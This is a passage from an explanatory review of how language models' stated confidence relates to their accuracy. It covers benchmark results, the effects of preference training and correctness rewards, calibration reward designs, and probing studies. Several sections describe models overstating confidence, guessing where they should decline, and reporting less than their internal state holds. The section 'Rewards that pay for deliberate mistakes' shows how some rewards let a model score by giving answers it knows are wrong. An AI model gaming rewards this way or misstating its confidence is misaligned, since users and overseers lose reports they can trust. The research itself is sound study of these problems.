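| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

When the exam first appeared, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80. Later models had errors of around 50. Only part of this drop reflects better self-knowledge, and the rest is the ceiling effect described earlier, because a more accurate model has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only 4 points lower than it would be if the model were always certain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro do about 20 points better than they would if always certain, so they lowered their confidence on these questions, though not nearly enough.

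Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. In Scale AI's list from August 2025, one model had 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72, and another had 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34.

With an error of 46 at 34% accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost certainly overconfident, although it was underconfident on Confidence Bench (perhaps with different settings). The choice of questions probably explains much of this reversal. A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong tends to keep those with a tempting wrong answer, and the previous section showed that such a selection can make anyone look overconfident. Scale AI applied the filter before Claude Opus 4.6 existed, but a new model may make the same mistakes as older ones.

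Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the exam's answer key. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly and confidently is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its overall index of AI capability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

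These problems don't fully excuse the error. Questions meant to be among the hardest experts can write usually look hard, and a model could lower its confidence for that reason alone, much as the reasoning models in LifeEval did when their guesses had to be accurate to within a year. The model with an error of 34 seems to have done something similar.

### Varied confidence on one test, flat on another

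A smaller experiment found a similar contrast within single models. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested eight models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one task and the worst on another. It scored 88 out of 100 on the first task, where it answered 24 questions and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It scored 41 on the second, where it answered 12 factual questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Oliveira calls the second task a test of predicting difficulty, but in both tasks the model only answers and states its confidence.

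Flash gave 100% confidence on 11 of the 12 facts and 95% on the other, which it answered correctly. If a company sent only answers with less than 80% confidence to a human checker, the checker would see none of Flash's mistakes on these facts.

The 47-point gap means little, because the two scores measure different things. The 88 is a correlation between confidence and correctness, rescaled so that no correlation gives 50. The 41 is a rescaled Brier score, minus a penalty for ratings that hardly vary, and Oliveira set the thresholds for that penalty after seeing the data. The automatic marker also rejected two correct answers because of how Flash wrote the names, such as "Robert B. Laughlin" where the answer key had no middle initial.

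These two problems account for most of the low score. With the answers as marked, Flash's ratings give a Brier component of about 67 out of 100 (Oliveira reports 60), and the penalty takes off another 26 points. If the two rejected answers are counted as correct, the component rises to 83. Flash would then have made two mistakes in 12 answers, far too few to show whether its confidence helps predict which of its answers are right on facts of this kind.

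The lack of variation in confidence is better established. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model each gave all 12 of its answers the same confidence level, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence averaged 92% on its correct answers and 79% on its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 85 on the first task, so a model can vary its confidence usefully on one set of questions and hardly at all on another, though the different rating scales may have contributed to the difference.

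### The model's own answer and the user's

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. A chat model receives a conversation divided into the user's messages and its own earlier replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense took multiple-choice questions on many subjects and presented each of the four options twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

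They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more confident the models were when the answer appeared as their own.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six models | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 | 7 | 31 |
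| Stated percentage | 18 | 2 | 35 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 3 | 46 |

Every model was more confident on every measure when an answer was presented as its own. Better answers cannot explain the extra confidence, because the researchers planted the same four options both as the model's own answers and as answers that were not its own. Three of the four options were always wrong, so a model with no idea which one was right should have given each 25% on average.

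As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it and then asking for a confidence rating. Calibration error was lower with this framing for all six models on all three measures. But anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will tend to reduce its calibration error, so this result does not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

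It's also uncertain how far the effect extends to real conversations with leading models. The models would probably not have chosen most of the planted answers, and they may treat their own answers differently. The largest model tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had the smallest gaps on the two measures of stated confidence, at 2 and 3 points. Models can also be confident in answers presented as someone else's. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave answers supplied by researchers an average confidence of 96%.

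### Choosing whether to answer

The newest models appear in a test that does not ask for a probability at all. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets the model say that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis, the testing firm where they work, revised the questions in October 2026. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it did not answer correctly:

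hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined)

The rate is 0% for a model that always admits when it doesn't know an answer, and 100% for one that always guesses instead.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
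| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for both Gemini models at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), the Chinese news site Huxiu also reports the rise from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon.

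The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its other results. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. With 79% right, it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Wrong answers therefore made up about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, give or take a few points for rounding. This rate covers only the questions it didn't get right. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 87% of the time.

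These rates depend heavily on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them, a 60% chance on 20 and a 20% chance on the other 20. Here is what it can expect under three policies:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if at least 90% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 7% | 54 |
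| Answer if at least 50% sure | 69 | 11 | 20 | 35% | 58 |
| Always answer | 73 | 27 | 0 | 100% | 46 |

The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in every row, but its hallucination rate ranges from 7% to 100%. The rate can therefore change when a boundary moves, as Maya's answers did when she became cautious about calling a sentence damaged. The middle policy has the highest net score because a right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A doctor who wants fewer wrong answers, even if that means more refusals, would prefer the first policy.

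A model that knows very little can also have a low rate if it declines to answer most of the time. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. On the version of the test used before October, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Declining often can't fully explain Carbon's results, however. Carbon led the AA-Omniscience ranking when it came out in October, and a model that refuses nearly every question gets a net score near zero. To lead with few wrong guesses, Carbon must have had some ability to tell which questions it could answer. The GPT-6.2 and Claude models may have the same ability but answer at lower confidence. Their hallucination rates aren't enough to determine this, and comparing the models' stated probabilities on the same questions would be more informative.

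Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium effort, whereas GPT-5's confidence ratings in Confidence Bench improved when it reasoned more. Carbon may have guessed more because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reach an answer that looks good enough to offer, but a comparison of only two effort settings is weak evidence for that.

The leading models have improved on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at launch that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six right answers for every wrong one. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 on the older questions, which implies it guessed on about 73% of the questions it didn't get right. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores,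 so the newer model did not benefit from an easier test.

Hu and colleagues point out that a model which can use tools must either rely on its memory or look something up. An overconfident model skips searches it needs, while an underconfident one wastes time and money searching for information it could have recalled correctly.

### How people read a model's confidence

Most users see a language model's answer and explanation but never a probability or a hallucination rate, so they have to judge from the wording whether to believe the answer. In a 2025 study that Steyvers and Peters draw on, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities and with whether the answers were correct.

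People who read the models' explanations overestimated how often the models were right. The models' token probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than these readers did. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality, much as they treat ease of reading or speed as a sign that their own answers are right. The participants who solved law-school problems with ChatGPT also overestimated how often it was right.

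The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's token probabilities, so that the wording expressed doubt when those probabilities were low. People's estimates became better calibrated, and they also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if readers understand phrases such as "probably" roughly as the model uses them. Research by Belém and colleagues, summarised by Steyvers and Peters, suggests that they do, because modern models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do on average.

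Matching an answer's wording to a model's confidence helps only if that confidence is informative. GPT-3.5's token probabilities were informative enough to help. Wording based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of its 12 facts would have made every answer sound certain, including the wrong ones.

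## How training can raise accuracy and spoil confidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which pushes its token probabilities towards calibration. Later stages teach it to write responses that people like and to solve problems whose answers a program can check. These stages often make the model more accurate, but they usually reward it only for its answers, so they don't train it to keep its confidence in line with its accuracy.

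### Why predicting text favours calibration

For each token in the training text, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. This penalty, the log loss, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that a phrase continues with "rain" in 70% of texts and with "snow" in 30%. A model that assigns 70% and 30% has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible, while one that assigns 99% and 1% averages 1.39.

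*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why even an imperfect model should get close to this. Suppose the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up 80% of its output but only 70% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly would then reduce the loss, so an easy improvement remains. The argument covers only one threshold, so it does not guarantee a low ECE.

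The model's probabilities match how often statements appear in text, which is not always how often they are true. If most writers repeat a misconception, a good predictor gives it a high probability. On an exam question, though, the letter most likely to follow "Answer:" is usually the correct one.

Calibration also does not stop a model from writing falsehoods. A model with no information about someone's birthday does best by spreading its probability evenly over the year. A date picked from those probabilities will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

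### Image classifiers that became too sure

Training with log loss does not guarantee calibration on new examples, as Guo and colleagues showed for image classifiers in 2017. They compared a small network designed in 1998 with a modern 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 photographs. The old network had an error rate of about 45%, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network lowered the error rate to about 31%, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

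Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies almost every training picture correctly. From then on, it can reduce its loss only by making its probabilities more extreme. This does no harm on the training pictures, but it leads the network to assign very high probabilities to its wrong answers on new pictures. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them got worse. Calibration was poorer in networks with more layers, wider layers, or less weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's parameters small.

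Some later image classifiers did not follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) reported that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier networks. Size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference. Greater accuracy therefore does not by itself make a network overconfident. Language models may avoid overconfidence in pretraining partly because they are trained on most passages only a few times and have less chance to memorise them.

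### Training on human preferences

After pretraining, developers commonly train a language model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known evidence that training after pretraining can harm calibration. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the expected calibration error of the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. The model's average exam score rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%.

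There is an objection to reading this as a loss of self-knowledge. After reinforcement learning, a model's probability of saying "yes" is a policy (a rule for choosing what to say) and need not be a belief. Suppose that a model is 70% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and that it earns one point for a right answer. If it says "yes" with probability s, its expected reward is

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

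This is largest when s is 1, so the model should say "yes" every time. A sensible person who is 70% sure would do the same. But under log loss, the best s is 0.7. The GPT-4 result therefore shows that token probabilities stopped being a good estimate of correctness, but the model might still have been able to state a good estimate if asked.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the stated confidence of two models before and after preference training. On a test of common sense, each version rated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. The ratings varied before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale after it.

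To find out why, they tested reward models on about 3,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse. One of the models, ArmoRM, rated the better response higher in 92% of the pairs. When the researchers added a random low confidence score to each better response and a random high one to each worse response, that share fell to 41%.

They also gave ArmoRM two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence score. It rated the high-confidence copy higher 97% of the time for the better responses and 87% of the time for the worse ones. Only favoring high confidence in the worse responses is clearly a fault, since a good response deserves high confidence. The bias was weaker in a second model, Tulu 2, which rated the high-confidence copy higher about 59% of the time whether the response was good or bad.

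This bias is plausibly linked to overconfidence in language models, and an experiment supports the link. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, a language model trained with it had an ECE 6.4 percentage points lower than after ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

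Preference training could also cause overconfidence without any bias towards confident wording, by exaggerating people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched them would favour it 70% of the time. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues found that preference-trained models favour the popular response by more than people do, which they call preference collapse. On multiple-choice questions, the same tendency makes a model strongly favour one option, whether or not it is correct. This fits the change in GPT-4's letter probabilities better than Leng and colleagues' account does, since a single letter contains no confident wording for a reward model to score highly.

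### Why guessing pays

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with correctness rewards, in which a model gets a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. If its best guess has probability p of being right, the average reward is p for guessing and 0 for "I don't know". Guessing is therefore better than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

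A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with nothing deducted for declining. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

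Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. This gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to build models that guess. The researchers recommend that established tests state in their instructions how confident a model should be before it answers, so that one model can adapt to any threshold. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

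### What correctness rewards do to stated confidence

The incentive to guess explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why its stated confidence would then be 100%. When training rewards only correctness, a right answer gets the same reward whether the stated confidence is 10% or 100%. The reward doesn't push stated confidence up or down, so it can drift.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the result in Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model. They trained it on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had an obvious reason for doubt. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

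| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Before | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | After | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

On HotpotQA, the ECE fell by 0.16, but only because of the ceiling effect. After training, the ECE was exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming certainty every time, and the AUROC of 0.50 also fits such a model. The six other sets give a better comparison because accuracy hardly changed there, and the ECE rose on those sets.

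An AUROC of 0.54 is already close to chance, so these results don't show that training destroyed a good ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's token probabilities also still carried some information about correctness. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, although these probabilities were far too high on average. On mathematics, the same measure was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.52.

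Other groups have since run similar comparisons. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, on mathematics problems. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) did the same with a different prompt in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models in *RL-ARC*. The table shows how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers before and after correctness training, on the kind of problem used in training.

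| Study | Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 40% to 63% | 0.54 to 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56% to 73% | 0.56 to 0.47 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41% to 57% | 0.58 to 0.45 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 33% to 59% | 0.61 to 0.51 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 56% to 67% | 0.51 to 0.66 |
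| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 46% to 57% | 0.61 to 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 44% to 71% | 0.64 to 0.78 |

Accuracy rose in every comparison, but the AUROC fell in five and rose in two. Both rises involve Qwen3-8B, which also had one of the falls, so the prompt or the training settings must matter. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt told models to analyse the weak points of their solution before giving a confidence score, which may have helped. Correctness rewards therefore often make confidence less informative, but not always.

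The harm to calibration is more consistent on unfamiliar material. When Lee and Lee tested the models on other kinds of question, ECE rose for all three. Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.34 to 0.48.

Training can also make token probabilities extreme, because a model that is 70% sure of "yes" earns the most reward for correctness by always answering "yes". During Ma and colleagues' training run, average confidence (apparently measured from token probabilities) rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their proof shows that a correctness reward gives a model no reason to spread probability across several responses. It does not show, as they claim, that the best policy always produces a single response, because any mixture of correct responses also earns the full reward.

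### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state its confidence during training and to subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

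The model maximizes its reward by stating q = p, which makes it calibrated. Its reward is then p², which rises with the chance that the answer is right, so this also encourages it to give the best answer it can find.

On HotpotQA, training with this joint reward gave an accuracy of 62.1%, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. The low ECE makes the confidence look better than it is, because the Brier score of 0.21 was only about a tenth better than the 0.235 the model would have scored by stating 62.1% every time. On the six other question sets, the ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the model trained for correctness alone but still high.

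Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The jointly trained model had an ECE of just 0.09 even without that reasoning.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

Some rewards for calibration are unsafe, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four schemes, assuming the model states its true probability of being right.

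| Chance of being right | Joint reward | Joint reward, squared error doubled | Correctness with log penalty | Squared error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0%, wrong on purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An honest attempt always earns more than a deliberate mistake under the joint reward, but under squared error alone, the deliberate mistake earns more unless the model is certain to be right. A logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, yet even with a full point for correctness, a deliberate mistake earns more reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Because the logarithm has no limit, a model that states its true probability still faces a small risk of a huge penalty, and a point for correctness is not enough to make up for it.

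*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions a reward must meet to avoid this problem. Honest confidence must earn the most, as with any proper scoring rule, and a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. The joint reward just passes, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 when confidence is 0%. Doubling the squared error breaks the second condition, because a right answer given with 0% confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0.

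Their analysis also connects the joint reward with Kalai and colleagues' penalties. Suppose a model states its confidence before a threshold t is drawn at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones. If its confidence is above t, the model scores 1 point for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Otherwise it scores 0. With a suitable distribution of thresholds, the average score is exactly the joint reward.

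Tan and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters under several schemes. With squared error or log loss alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. The log penalty combined with correctness had more selective effects. These are its results on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the relevant paragraphs:

| Difficulty | Correctness reward only | Correctness with log penalty | Joint reward |
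|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 20% | 63% |
| Medium | 43% | 6% | 42% |
| Hard | 21% | 2% | 20% |

The model gave up most often on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of its wrong answers were responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user might prefer to a guess. With the log penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by declining than by trying whenever it is less than 65% sure. But nobody chose that threshold, and the model also gave up on many easy questions it could have answered. Cutting the weight of the log penalty to about a fifth left accuracy nearly unchanged, because a deliberate mistake then increases the expected reward only when the model has almost no chance of being right.

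Even among immune rewards, some penalize a model more for being overconfident than for being equally underconfident, and others do the reverse. In most of the experiments, models became less overconfident as the penalty for overconfidence increased.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues prove that the joint reward is highest when a model gives its best answer with calibrated confidence, so at the optimum neither aim costs the other anything. Ma and colleagues argue that in practice the two aims pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Four studies have compared accuracy under the two rewards in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

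| Study | Model and task | Correctness reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% or 60.4% | 56.5% |
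| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% |

The joint reward gave lower accuracy in all eight comparisons, usually by up to 3 points. Several of these differences could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that chance would put all eight in the same direction. In Ma and colleagues' study, the size of the drop depends on which baseline is used. The correctness-trained model got 60.4% right when it only had to answer, and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do.

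To prove a conflict, they suppose that a model answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts, with 90% confidence, and wrongly in the other 60%, with 80% confidence. Its average confidence is 84%, far above its accuracy. Making the correct response more common raises accuracy but also average confidence, which was already too high. Making the wrong response more common lowers both average confidence and accuracy.

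The proof applies only if the model is overconfident and, on average, more confident when it is correct. It also assumes that the accuracy that confidence should match stays fixed, which is doubtful. If the share of correct responses rises from 40% to 50%, average confidence rises from 84% to 85%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 44 points to 35, so calibration improves too. In such a case, the proof does not show that the joint reward itself creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

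Another property of the joint reward could explain the lost accuracy. At stated confidence q, a right answer receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q². The gap between them is 2q, whereas under a correctness reward it is always 1. On a hard problem where the model honestly states 10% confidence, a right answer therefore scores only 0.2 points more than a wrong one. The best policy is still to find the right answer, but the model has less incentive to improve on the problems where it has most to learn. Many training algorithms rescale rewards within each group of attempts, which restores the size of the incentive, but random differences in stated confidence then make up more of the training signal.

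Accuracy and calibration can conflict during training even when they don't conflict at the optimum. The theorem describes a model that can already choose any answer and any confidence. Training moves a real model in small steps based on a few attempts at each problem, and a reward with the right maximum can still give weak or noisy guidance towards it.

The pattern of losses fits this explanation fairly well. When both of Ma and colleagues' models had to state their confidence, the jointly trained one scored slightly higher on the three easier mathematics tests (90.2% against 88.0% on the easiest) but lower on the two hardest (32.8% against 40.0% on one of them). Those two tests have only 30 problems each, so the evidence is weak. On one of Tan and colleagues' mathematics datasets, the joint reward lowered scores by 0.1 points on easy problems and 1.1 points on hard ones.

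If the aims of accuracy and calibration interfere with each other during training, separating them should help. In Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, the reward for correctness changes only how the model generates its reasoning and answer, and a separate reward changes only how it generates its confidence figure. The target for that figure is the average of the attempt's outcome and the success rate across eight attempts at the same problem. Accuracy was 60.8%, as good as with correctness rewards alone, and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for the joint reward. Without the separation, accuracy dropped to 57.3% and ECE doubled.

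DCPO has a theoretical weakness, however, because its penalty, the absolute difference between confidence and target, is not a proper scoring rule. A model that succeeds in 70% of attempts, and cannot tell which ones, would minimise its penalty by stating 85% confidence.

CREDO, a method Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, removes another source of noise. When a model writes its confidence as text, it may write 60% one time and 80% the next for the same answer, and training penalizes the variation. Models also tend to use only a few round numbers. CREDO adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes their relative probability as the model's confidence. Because this is a smooth function of the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better number by chance.

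CREDO also uses confidence to improve the answers. A surprising result, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success, counts for more in training than one that the model predicted. In a single training run on mathematics, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| Joint reward | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
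| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| CREDO without extra weight for surprises | 72.1% | 0.122 | 0.904 |

In the last row, CREDO without the extra weight for surprises was about as accurate as correctness training and much better calibrated, so teaching the model good confidence did not reduce its accuracy. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from using that confidence to decide which attempts to learn from. The benefit to users is even clearer when each model answers only the half of the mathematics problems on which it is most confident. Over three training runs, CREDO got 98.6% of these right and correctness training got 92.7%.

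Accuracy and calibration may still trade off when developers train a model too much. Xiao and colleagues distinguish two regimes. Preference-trained models are normally in the first, where they can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Further fine-tuning can move a model into the second, where improving either accuracy or calibration makes the other worse.

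## What happens between a model's answer and its stated confidence

When a language model states high confidence in a wrong answer, it may contain no information that the answer is doubtful, or it may contain that information and fail to report it. In the first case, only a better model would help. In the second, developers could make the model's confidence more useful without improving its answers.

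Token probabilities often separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, which is the main reason to suspect a failure of reporting. Steyvers and Peters call this a consistent finding. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

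In reasoning models, however, stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons. Such a model's reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the token probability is close to 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. Token probabilities can also be badly calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports ECEs of 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities on mathematics problems, but only 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence.

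### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right.

Miao and Ungar had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then fitted a probe to predict the share of correct answers from a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy. A second probe predicted stated confidence, and the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activations. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that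 forecasts events. Probes recovered a well-calibrated estimate from that model, but its stated probabilities distorted the estimate.

A successful probe is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. Researchers fit it using the correct answers, which the model does not have. Miao and Ungar's probe also uses activations from the end of the question, before the model starts answering, so it can identify hard questions but not a particular mistake.

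The paper also reports that reasoning about a problem makes the patterns for confidence and accuracy oppose each other. But in the paper's prompt, the model rates its confidence before solving the problem, so the reasoning can't be the cause.

### How a rating forms in Gemma 3

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from answer to rating in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model answered trivia questions and then chose from a list of confidence levels. In the text it processed, the answer came first, followed by a line break, the instructions for rating confidence and a colon. The model wrote its rating after the colon.

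The researchers wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence at the colon, when it has to give a rating, or earlier. A language model processes text from left to right, so any confidence signal in its activations at the line break must have formed before it processed the request for a rating that follows.

The first experiment used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations. The pattern was the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

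The researchers next used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They first replaced the answer with an average of other answers, and confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, and restoring them at the colon brought back nearly all of it.

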